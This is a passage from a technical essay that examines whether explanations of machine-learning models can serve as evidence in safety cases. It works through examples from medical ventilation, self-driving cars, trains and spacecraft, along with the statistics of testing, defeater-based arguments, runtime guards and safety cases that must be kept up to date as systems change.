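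The second network's strong performance is also a problem for the ventilation safety case. None of the five alternatives to the convolutional network in that case had an AUC above 0.83, but the comparison of the two networks shows that a suitable rival existed. The significance of the convolutional network being the best of six therefore depends on how the other five were chosen.

### Robustness for one patient

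For G9, Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman who the network predicted would need continued ventilation. An output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue.

| | Her record | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure left in the lungs after a breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Successful | Successful | Successful |
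| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Number of other features changed | – | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

At least five features change in each counterfactual. The researchers conclude that the network is robust for this patient, but they add that one patient is not enough and mark G9 as needing more work.

Even the conclusion about one patient goes too far. Five is the smallest number of changes in the three counterfactuals that the search found, but a smaller set might also work. All three counterfactuals in the table change the lung pressure, the breathing trial and the ventilator mode. In the third, the other two changes are tiny: blood oxygen falls from 98 to 96 and the volume of a breath rises from 541 to 560. If someone restored those two features to their original values and ran the network again, and the output stayed below 0.5, three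 changes would be enough.

Counting features is also a crude measure of robustness. A network that recommended ventilation for every patient would have no counterfactuals, so it would count as perfectly robust even though it would be useless. Staff want the output to stay the same when a sensor reading fluctuates slightly and to change when the patient successfully breathes unaided. An engineer could check the first requirement by adding realistic measurement noise to every test patient's record and counting how many predictions flip, or by using the formal methods that Jia and colleagues mention to prove that no small change can flip them.

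All three counterfactuals include a successful breathing trial, though it is not among the five features with the highest average attributions. Staff run breathing trials and change modes when they think a patient may be nearly ready. This strengthens the suspicion that the network's output follows the staff's actions.

### What the ventilation case supports

Jia and colleagues say the evidence is not enough to justify deploying the network and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They also say developers should regenerate the explanations whenever they update the model. For this safety case, that would mean redoing the attributions and counterfactuals, asking clinicians to review the new ranking, and perhaps reconsidering which patients to exclude.

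We can judge what the explanations contribute by asking what could replace them. Comparing the two trained versions across all test patients would replace the influence scores in G3. Tests with noisy records would replace the counterfactuals in G9 and be better evidence. The attributions in G10 are harder to replace, because people can test whether the network relies on something absurd only if they already suspect it.

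Jia and colleagues also use a hexagon to show how explainability relates to safety in general. Its axes are performance, data management, robustness, explainability, the design of the interface between human and machine, and other safety controls. The area inside the shape gives a rough impression of safety. They call it a heuristic and admit that most of the axes have no agreed measure. The area also depends on the order of the axes, because for scores r₁ to r₆ it is about 0.43 × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r₆r₁). A system that scores 1 on three axes and 0 on the others has an area of 0.87 if the three are neighbours and zero if they alternate. A gain in explainability could also offset a loss in performance, which would not benefit any patient.

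### Spacecraft, cars and trains

Later projects have tried to bring explanations into safety cases for vehicles. The best known is SAFEXPLAIN, which the European Union funded from 2022 to 2025, with case studies on cars, trains and spacecraft. According to its description on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results, the project started from the premise that deep learning's lack of explainability and traceability conflicts with functional safety requirements.

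Much of what the project built detects when a prediction may be unreliable rather than explaining why the model made it. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the work up to March 2024, lists three things the project's tools can detect: an input unlike the training data, such as a dog shown to a model trained only on people; a model that may be unreliable even on familiar inputs; and an input with too little information, such as overlapping objects. These warnings are useful, and a safety case could cite tests of how often they work. But they would probably not have helped with the advertising board, because a clear picture of a red octagon in good light looks familiar and contains plenty of information.

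SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes a car, run in a simulator, with a learned detector for lanes and objects, written rules for when to brake, a supervisor that monitors for anomalies, and an overlay that displays detections and warnings. An investigator could see the detections on the overlay and read the braking rules to learn exactly why those detections made the car brake, but neither would explain why the detector misclassified a logo as a sign.

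For the spacecraft, the Italian company AIKO built a system that estimates another satellite's position and orientation from camera images during approach. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that in a live demonstration the diagnostics detected every fault the team had introduced, including sensor noise, delayed frames and changes to the model. AIKO calls this explainable AI in action. It is evidence that the monitor detected those faults, but AIKO gives no figures for false alarms or for faults the team had not planned. In the railway study, SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* suggests only that explainability "may also help" by adding ways to diagnose faults. The engineers simulated the inputs and outputs.

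The German project safe.trAIn produced an example safety case for a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the track. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the approach. The team listed at least 20 concerns specific to AI, and the safety case has to show that each one is under control. Engineers split a concern into goals for the system, turn each goal into a requirement they can check, and collect evidence that the system meets it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates these steps on a component that marks which pixels of an image belong to the track.

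"Lack of explainability" is number 15 on the list. In this safety case, explanation is therefore mainly something the system must have, as in Ward and Habli's template, rather than evidence for a claim about obstacles. Zeller and Schnitzer believe that existing evaluations of explainability can deal with the concern. They handle transparency to users separately, with documentation and a manual that describes roughly how the model decides. They acknowledge that they could not show some other concerns to be under control, including unreliability in rare situations, the gap between synthetic and real images, and uncertainty, which the project did not address. The evaluations of explainability did not resolve the problem of rare situations, which matters much more than lack of explainability for a train that may meet a fallen tree in fog.

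Explanations may have helped in the search for weaknesses. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* mentions a tool called ScrutinAI that lets engineers visually explore where a model fails. It also reports that the TÜV organisations in the project, which inspect and certify technical systems in Germany, prepared a conceptual assessment. This assessment evaluates the approach and does not give permission to run a train.

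*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that follow spoken or written instructions. It builds a partial safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator and comments on what it is doing. The hazard analysis lists the commentary as one of the system's five functions, but the argument is developed only for whether the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and accepts safe ones. The paper leaves explainability to future work. This order of priorities seems right, because the path a model drives need not match its commentary. If a car writes "I will not reverse" and then reverses, only a test of its movement would reveal the failure.

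### Readable rules for where a detector works

The most detailed use of explanation in these later projects concerns a detector's mistakes rather than its inner workings. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) ran a standard object detector on thousands of road images and recorded when it missed an object. They then trained a second model to link the misses to weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. This model sorted the images into ten groups, each with a typical example and a rule stating whether to expect the detector to be reliable in similar conditions.

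Two groups came out as unreliable, one a dark city street on a clear night with low contrast and the other an overcast city street by day. The researchers excluded both from the specified operating domain and kept the other eight, one of which had a snowy city street by day as its typical example. Anyone can read this specification and question it. An engineer might ask why snow is acceptable and cloud is not, or how many snowy images there were. The exclusions are harder to apply, because each gives a single set of values, such as a brightness of 18.167, and someone has to decide how close conditions can come to those values while the car is still allowed to drive. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one example may not represent a whole group.

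They then calculated a crash rate for their safety case. They assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, it travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the chance of such an encounter is about 0.0022 per frame. They put the rate of misses in the remaining conditions at 0.232 and assumed, to be cautious, that every miss causes a crash:

0.0022 × 0.232 × 1 ≈ 0.0005 per frame.

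That is about 18 crashes an hour. The true rate would be far lower, because in their setup the car crashes only after 14 missed frames in a row. The probability of 14 misses in a row is much higher than 0.232¹⁴ (about one in a billion), because that figure assumes misses are independent, and whatever hides a car in one frame usually hides it in the next. The safety case needs a measured rate of long runs of misses, which the readable rules do not provide.

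Salvi and colleagues also used the rules as a monitor that switches the detector off when the monitor predicts a miss. They compared this monitor with four alternatives on images from within the operating domain. The table gives the results for hazardous misses, with shares calculated from their scores.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Frames with a needless intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
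| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Readable rules | 0% | 3% |

The results support the abstract's claim that the readable monitor kept the detector available, but not its claim that the monitor increased safety more than its rivals. The monitor hardly ever intervened, and it caught none of the hazardous misses. There were only about 11, so a monitor that intervened at random in 3% of frames would probably have caught none either. The other monitors did little better than random intervention at the same rates, and a car whose monitor intervened in 40% of frames would be unusable.

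Salvi and colleagues argue that the monitor could add little because the operating domain already excluded the worst conditions. But the detector still missed at least one object in about 41% of the validation images inside that domain, though few of those misses were hazardous. Comparing the rates of hazardous misses inside and outside the domain on new images would test the explanation directly. If the rates were similar, the exclusions would not be making the car safer.

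## The argument from explanation to safety, premise by premise

None of these safety cases relies on explanations alone, but a company could try to build one that does. Suppose the developers of the stop-sign detector explain a large sample of its decisions, find a sensible reason behind every one, and conclude that the car is acceptably safe. In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

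1. The explanations are faithful to the model.
2. What holds for the decisions they explained holds across the operating domain.
3. It still holds for the system now running.
4. The reasons they found are ones that control the hazards.
5. The remaining risk is low enough.

Engineers can test faithfulness by intervening on the model, and many popular explanations fail this test. They can also check whether an explanation still holds after an update by rerunning it on the new version. The other three premises are harder to support.

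Small doubts about each premise also add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) multiply the confidence in independent claims to get the confidence in the claim they jointly support. Five independent premises, each held with 90% confidence, give 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the premises may depend on one another, the safe course is to add the five 10% doubts, which guarantees only 50% confidence in the conclusion.

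### From 200 decisions to the whole operating domain

A local explanation reveals little about other inputs unless one knows more about the model, as Günther and colleagues proved, so the developers have to rely on sampling. Suppose they choose 200 decisions at random from a month of driving, explain each one and find no faulty reason. If a share q of all the car's decisions had faulty reasons, the chance of such a clean sample would be

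(1 − q)²⁰⁰.

If the share of decisions with faulty reasons, q, is 1.5%, the chance of finding no faults in the sample is about 5%. The developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of decisions have faulty reasons. If their method misses half of the faults, each sampled decision has only a q/2 chance of revealing one, and the limit doubles to about 3%.

Even the lower limit is too high for a car. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and 1.5% of those is 540. Most would probably do no harm, but the sample can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developers would have to explain 3 million decisions. Reviewing them at one a minute would take one person about 28 years of full-time work. A program could review explanations faster, but then someone would have to show that the program recognises a faulty reason.

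The arithmetic also assumes that the method misses faults at random. Attributions computed frame by frame would have missed the discarded tracking history in Tempe every time, and if the method cannot detect a fault, no sample size can limit the share of decisions that fault might affect. The sampled decisions must be independent as well, and two hundred consecutive decisions cover only 20 seconds of one road. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that successive decisions may be linked, which makes independence at best an approximation.

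Random samples tend to miss rare situations, which are as rare in the sample as they are on the road. If the advertising board affects one decision in 100,000, a sample of 200 has a 0.2% chance of including it. The developers could add pictures of the board, but only because they already know about it. Suppose there are also 1,000 odd situations that nobody has thought of, such as a cyclist carrying a mirror, and each affects one decision in a million. The sample has an 18% chance of including at least one, but even then it would probably reveal nothing about the other 999. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses such fat tails, in which individually rare events add up to a substantial part of the risk.

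Deliberately sampling difficult situations helps, but engineers need a list of those situations, and they must know how often each occurs to combine the results into an overall rate. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that engineers can never fully characterise how often each input occurs in a domain as complex as driving. Any rate they measure, whether of failures or of faulty reasons, is therefore an approximation.

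For some networks, it is possible to prove that no sufficiently small change to an image alters its label, which extends the result for each sampled image to nearly identical ones. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) object that the choice of "sufficiently small" is arbitrary and that nobody can list in advance all the images that would need such a proof. They add that an attacker could make a large change instead, such as covering a stop sign.

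### Describing a reason and justifying it

Even if the developers knew the true reason for every decision, they would still have to show that decisions made for those reasons keep the car out of danger. McDermid and colleagues distinguish between describing how a prediction came about and giving good reasons for it, and that distinction matters most here.

An explanation might correctly show that a pedestrian detector relies on the pattern of two moving legs. Whether that is a good reason for its decisions depends on facts about the road, such as how many pedestrians wear long coats or use wheelchairs, and how often the detector misses them. Examining the detector alone cannot supply those facts or settle how many misses are tolerable.

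Judging reasons by how sensible they sound can lead us to reject reliable ones and accept unreliable ones. The dark shadow beneath a car could be a dependable cue in daylight, even though using it to recognise cars may seem like a mistake. "It is red and eight-sided" sounds like a good reason to report a stop sign, but a detector that relies on it could make the car brake for a red, eight-sided advertisement.

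A well-justified decision can still end in a collision if the car's information is wrong. The car's path planner uses a model of the surroundings that the perception system builds from sensor data. If that model shows an empty lane, "the lane is empty" is a sound reason to keep going and a faithful explanation of the planner's decision, but the car may still hit a person the perception system missed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that the model must be accurate but that nobody can assure its accuracy when a learned system builds it.

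A car can also brake for a good reason but too late. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops with 9 metres to spare. If it waits one second before braking, as Uber's software was designed to do, it travels 15 metres in that second and hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. "Braking for a pedestrian" is an equally true explanation in both cases.

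Other accidents come from interactions among parts that all work as intended. Suppose the requirements allow a detector to miss a pedestrian in one frame out of three, and the tracking software reports an object only after it has been detected in three consecutive frames. Both rules are reasonable, and the second one filters out false alarms. But if the detector misses the pedestrian in every third frame, the tracker never reports the pedestrian. Engineers who explained and approved each component separately would not notice the problem.

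Bugs in the ordinary code around a network can also undermine a correct explanation. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and missing checks on data. The missing checks could let the program load wrong but plausible parameters into the network. If engineers computed their explanations on a copy with the right parameters, the explanations would be faithful to a model the car was not running.

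### How much risk remains

The premise that the remaining risk is low enough is almost the same as the conclusion. If the developers could establish it directly, they would not need the other four premises. The obvious way to do so is to test the system until it has run long enough without a failure.

Let p be the highest acceptable probability of failure in one trial. If the true probability were p or higher, the chance of n trials without a failure would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So it takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to support a failure rate below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to support a rate below one in a million. The arithmetic is the same as for the explained decisions, but the events counted are actual failures instead of faulty reasons.

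*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. A fleet of 5,000 cars driving 55,000 miles a year each could do this in a year. But the result would strictly apply only to software that stayed the same all year, and a fatal crash might lead to a redesign that made the earlier miles less relevant.

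Explanations offer no comparable way to estimate a rate of deaths. To get one from "fewer than 1.5% of decisions have faulty reasons", someone would need to know how often a faulty reason leads to a wrong action and how often a wrong action leads to a fatal crash. They would also have to count the fatal crashes that happen despite sound reasons.

Tests without a failure give very little reassurance about a fleet, however. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after n hours without a failure, the odds of another n hours without one are only about even. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, the chance is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. A fleet of 1,000 cars drives as many hours in one hour as a single test car drives in 1,000.

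Prior confidence that the system contains no faults can extend the prediction about tenfold. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that it has none before a test of n hours, and the test produces no failures. Even on the worst assumption about the other 10%, the chance of running ten times as long without failure is about 93%. Nearly all of that 93% comes from the initial 90%, so the source of the initial figure matters a great deal.

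### What explanations could add to testing

Zhao and colleagues show how much prior confidence in a car's safety can reduce the test driving needed. They suppose that a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers and has some confidence, before road testing, that it has succeeded. They make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence. For instance, they assume that if the company has failed, its cars are only slightly worse than human drivers, which is the hardest failure to detect.

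At a starting confidence of 90%, the odds that the company has met its target are 9 to 1. The company needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, so the test has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. At a starting confidence of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and the test has to multiply them by 171. The table adds a case with even odds, calculated from the same formula.

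| Confidence before testing that the target is met | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

If good explanations could raise the developers' confidence from 50% to 90%, the developers would need about 204 million fewer miles of testing. This may be the most valuable contribution explanations could make to a safety argument, but the increase is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence in the target, about one death in 9 billion miles, on relatively simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A few hundred sensible explanations are much weaker grounds. If the developers claimed 90% confidence when their evidence warranted only 50%, and stopped testing after 69 million miles, they would believe they were 95% sure when they should be only 68% sure.

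Explanations can more easily give reasons to expect particular test results to carry over to new conditions. Suppose the test images contained only clean stop signs, and interventions on the detector confirmed that it relies on the outline and ignores the lettering. Engineers would then have reason to expect it to cope with mud on the letters, but also reason to worry about snow on the edges, so they could spend their remaining tests on snow.

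Investigating failures can also make test results more informative. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. A log might record that the monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions, but not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. They find that such coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. The missing detail can be hard to recover. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, that does not show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. This reconstruction also explains something, but it explains an event on the road, which a heat map for the monitor's decision would not do.

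### Do test results mean anything without a mechanism?

Some people would go further and say that nobody can extrapolate from a test without understanding the mechanism that produced the result. The best argument for this view starts from the fact that infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of tests and differ everywhere else. An engineer reading a conventional program may see that it treats all distances above 20 metres the same way, so a test at 25 metres also covers 30. No comparable rule links a network's behaviour on one image to its behaviour on the next. Without understanding the mechanism, the engineer also can't tell which differences between the test and the real road matter.

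Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, come close to this position. They write that "testing is not enough", and that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list causal explanation as a type of argument that a safety case can use, and mechanistic evidence as a type of evidence. But they consider the internals of large networks too opaque for arguments that rely entirely on understanding each component.

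Medicine suggests that the strict version of this view is wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they were right to expect it to relieve the next patient's headache. Random sampling supports conclusions about the population sampled, even when nobody knows the mechanism.

Defenders of the view could answer that decades of experience with adults gave no warning of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness that researchers linked to aspirin in children around 1980. This is a fair point about extrapolating to a new population, but doctors had known Vane's mechanism for nearly a decade by then and had not predicted the problem from it. A partial explanation may be true and still leave out the difference that matters. For cars, this suggests that engineers can trust random tests within the conditions they sampled,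 but outside those conditions they need both some understanding of the mechanism and new tests.

### From the cause of an error to the harm

Burton gives explanation a smaller and more definite role. His model traces the five steps by which a flaw in development can lead to harm. The table applies this model to the advertising board.

| Step | What happened | How engineers could find it |
|---|---|---|
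| Cause | The training data included mislabelled pictures of shop-front signs | Influential examples |
| Insufficiency | The detector relies on colour and outline and ignores size | Attributions, followed by interventions |
| Triggering condition | A red, eight-sided logo comes into view | Counterfactuals or a search for failures |
| Error | The detector reports a stop sign | Tests on labelled images |
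| Failure | The software downstream accepts the report and the car brakes | Tests of the whole car |

Explanations are most useful for the first three steps. They do not show how often the triggering condition occurs on real roads or how often the rest of the software catches the error before it does harm.

Burton divides the evidence for safety into four categories: direct measurements of the failure rate, evaluations of the model's insufficiencies, measures that catch errors during operation, and measures taken during design. He thinks none of these would usually be convincing alone. For instance, an average error rate does not show whether errors come in long runs. For measures during operation, he asks what proportion of each type of dangerous error they catch.

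Explainability is part of evaluating insufficiencies, along with robustness and the distribution of errors. Burton warns that explainability metrics may not directly measure anything that leads to errors, though they can increase confidence in other analyses. He also says that a lack of explainability makes other safety measures less effective because it hinders the search for causes.

Burton requires engineers to argue, for all such evidence, that the property they measure correlates clearly with the safety-relevant failures that remain. The developers of the stop-sign detector could test this by training 20 versions and comparing them. If the versions whose attributions depend most on colour also brake most often for red advertisements, a colour score would be evidence about risk. If there is no such relation, the score does not belong in the safety case, even if it is faithful. Burton's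 framework does not supply the thresholds, and in his example of a pedestrian detector, engineers must fill in the critical distance and the required detection rate. He accepts that some "leap of faith" from the evidence to the system's actual performance will remain, and aims to make it as small as possible.

### Building the case around its defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters central to the safety case. They distinguish undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence does not adequately support the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. If an engineer finds that the detector ignores size, this undercuts the test results, because the test set may contain few red octagons of the wrong size. If the car then brakes in every frame when shown the advertising board, this rebuts the claim that the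 detector rarely reports signs that don't exist.

Developers can reasonably use explanations to identify possible undercutting defeaters that accuracy figures would not reveal, as in the ventilation network example, and then run tests to determine whether there is a rebutting defeater. An explanation can be useful in this way even if it later proves unfaithful, since the worst result is an unnecessary test. An unfaithful explanation is much more harmful when developers use it to reassure people, because then nobody runs the test.

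Engineers can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or openly accepting it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when a thorough search has left no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. They also recommend that a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) justify such efforts by pointing out that the people who judge a safety case are prone to confirmation bias.

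Their standard for evidence creates problems for explanations. Evidence e has to distinguish the claim c from its negation, and one measure of how well it does so is

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c)).

The measure is near 0 when the evidence would be about equally likely whether the claim were true or false, and 1 when the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false. Suppose 90% of safe detectors and 70% of unsafe detectors would produce 200 sensible-looking explanations. The measure is then (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.13. If 90% of safe detectors and 5% of unsafe detectors would pass a test on 500 red octagonal advertisements, the measure for passing is about 0.89. These percentages are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to numbers. But anyone who offers explanations as evidence of safety should be able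 to argue that an unsafe system would probably have produced different explanations.

Test results have to meet the same standard. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that "passed N tests" is worthless as evidence if failures are ignored, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests. The claim has to be that the system passed N tests in a row and that nobody observed any other failures. The testers also need a reliable way to tell a pass from a failure. If they validated it only on an earlier version of the system, and the requirements have since changed, that validation may be worthless.

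The approach does not determine how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies it to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, leaves specific thresholds to practitioners. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the method for calculating how doubts reduce confidence as "very much a research topic". There is also no way to know that a search for defeaters is complete. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters drawn from published safety cases to guide engineers in the search, but leaves tests with users for future work. A list based on past cases may also omit defeaters that are new to learned systems.

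### Guarding a model that nobody can explain

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) advise engineers to treat the learned model as an untrusted black box and to have other components check its outputs as the system runs. They call this the "safe use of AI", in contrast to "safe AI". Engineers still need to understand how the whole system works and fails, but they do not need an explanation of the learned model.

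This is attractive because it takes far fewer trials. Suppose a car's main system makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 demands, and an independent guard fails to stop one in 1,000 of those decisions. Together they let through one dangerous decision per million demands. Showing this by testing the whole car would take 3 million failure-free trials, while showing a rate of one in 1,000 for either part takes only 3,000.

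The guard's 3,000 trials must all be cases in which the main system was wrong, and ordinary driving would take 3 million demands to produce that many. Engineers therefore save effort only if they can create realistic failures on purpose or verify the guard by other means, which is much easier if the guard is simple conventional software. The two components must also fail independently. If 1% of the main system's errors happen in fog that also blinds the guard, the pair lets through about 11 errors per million demands instead of one.

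A guard can also cause accidents by intervening when it shouldn't, which was Uber's reason for delaying emergency braking. To protect against the advertising board, a guard would have to overrule the detector, perhaps by checking a map of known stop signs. The car might then drive past a new sign missing from the map.

Perception is the hardest part to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned path keeps a safe distance from the objects the car has detected, but finding an object it missed may require another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and recommend a guard that differs from the main system, such as in its sensors or training. But two networks trained on similar roads may miss the same unusual pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues had written in 2019 that nobody knew whether the diverse layers of protection normal in traditional safety engineering were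 feasible for systems based on machine learning.

Explanations can still be useful in this approach, as outputs for another program to check. If someone claims that 8,633 is not a prime number and gives 89 × 97 as the reason, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, however the person found them. Similarly, a planner could output a path and its distance from each object, and a simple program could recalculate the distances and reject the path if any were too small. Such an explanation does not have to be faithful, because the check would be just as valid if the planner had guessed. But the program calculates the distances from the perception system's list of object positions, so if a pedestrian is missing from that list, a path straight through the pedestrian will pass the check.

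## Safety cases for systems that change after approval

A fleet of 5,000 cars would have to drive for a year, about 275 million miles, without a death or a software update to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the company updates the cars every month, each version drives about 23 million miles. A month without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 13 fatal events per 100 million miles, which is 12 times the rate for human drivers. A company that updates its software often therefore has to reuse evidence from earlier versions, and needs a good reason to believe that it still applies.

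### What breaks when the model changes

A safety case is supposed to last as long as the system does. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), the safety researcher Ewen Denney describes it as an active document that engineers update as they learn more about hazards and how well their safeguards work. He thinks critics are unfair to assume that "you get it approved and then forget about it", though the Nimrod case suggests that the criticism is sometimes fair.

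A safety argument typically depends on things that can change and often do. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* lists seven, including the design, the environment, the list of hazards and the claims about how well safeguards work. Yet the traditional view, as *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises it, is that a safety case establishes enough confidence to approve a system and its argument should rarely change afterwards. On this view, if experience in operation forces a change, the argument was invalid to begin with.

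After engineers retrain the stop-sign detector, it must still report non-existent signs in fewer than 1% of frames. But the test results for this requirement describe the old detector, so they no longer support the claim that the detector meets it, or the higher-level claim about rear-end collisions. Retraining can also make a safeguard in the downstream software ineffective, even though that software hasn't changed. The software ignores a false report that lasts a single frame, which doesn't help if the new detector's false reports tend to last five frames. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls safety arguments "a web of dependencies" and warns that written reports often obscure these knock-on effects.

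Changing a learned component can also affect the safety case for the whole system. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, the safety case that developers build for the component with York's AMLAS method forms part of that larger case. An engineer who changes the detector has to review both cases.

### Linking claims to live measurements

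Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a more active approach in their 2015 paper *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. A dynamic safety case connects the claims in the argument to data from the running system. Habli describes a four-step cycle. Engineers identify the doubts in the case and choose a measurement for each. They monitor those measurements, analyse whether any has crossed its threshold, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

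Software could carry out some responses automatically. In one of Habli's examples, part of an argument assumes that traffic density stays below a limit. If density exceeds the limit, a rule removes the branches of the argument that depend on the assumption. In another, a rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence whenever confidence in a claim drops too low. The second rule is easier to defend, because deleting a branch keeps the document accurate but still leaves someone to decide what to do about the aircraft in flight.

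*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) applies the approach to an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller keeps it near the centreline of the runway. In the paper's example, the highest acceptable risk is one overrun off the side of the runway per million taxi operations. Denney and Pai turn this limit into a safety indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold (one overrun) and a period (a million operations).

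This indicator would not be very informative. If overruns are independent and the true rate equals the target, there is a 26% chance of two or more in a million operations, which would be a false alarm. If the true rate is twice the target, there is a 41% chance of one or none, in which case nobody would notice the excess. An airline with 1,000 taxi operations a day would also need almost three years to complete a million, and by then it would probably have replaced the network.

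Denney and Pai add indicators for the safeguards that should prevent an overrun. For example, they count how often the system fails to disengage the network when it should. Such failures are more common than overruns, so they reveal problems sooner. They also define indicators for particular conditions, but the overruns allowed under each condition can add up to more than the overall limit. If 10% of operations take place on a wet runway at dusk, they allow one overrun in 100,000 of those operations. Ten such conditions, each using its full allowance, would produce ten overruns per million operations instead of the one allowed overall.

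Their main worry is practical drift, in which a system gradually moves away from the risk level the authority approved. An airport might let aircraft taxi a little further from the centreline to get them off the runway faster. Nothing bad happens, so people conclude the change was safe and relax something else. A series of model updates could erode a safety margin in the same way, and counting only accidents would not reveal it.

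Attributions could be among the measurements. If the taxiing network started to rely on the lights at the runway's edge instead of the centreline, it would be sensible to create an urgent task for an engineer. Steady attributions should add little confidence, because a model's behaviour can change while its attributions stay the same.

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose using the safety argument itself to choose what to monitor. This should stop engineers from collecting whatever is easiest to measure. But there is little experience to show how well any of this works. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) found that practical applications were still scarce ten years after dynamic safety cases were first proposed.

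### A template for planned changes

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote a template for the part of a safety case that deals with change. Its top claim is that the deployed system will continue to be safe and effective. Three claims support it: the agreed changes are adequate, engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation has the means to manage change. The last claim covers responses to events on very different timescales, from a component failure that needs immediate attention to a new law that takes years to arrive.

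The template requires engineers to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of not updating. Keeping an old version that has a serious flaw is not cautious, but the risk is easy to forget because that version already has a safety case.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained model performs as well as the old one. They doubt that tests will reveal the full impact of a change to a learned component, so they also recommend releasing the retrained model to a few vehicles first. Several versions may then be on the road at the same time, and engineers have to show that they interact safely.

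The template comes with a list of defeaters and possible responses. One defeater is that changes may come too often for anyone to review each one, in which case the company can set limits in advance on how far the parameters may move and monitor the system continuously. Explanation appears in the response to a different defeater, the need to support accident investigations. Companies should log enough, and make the system explainable enough, for someone to analyse an incident afterwards. If a fleet runs several versions, the log has to record which version was driving.

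### Updating a pedestrian detector

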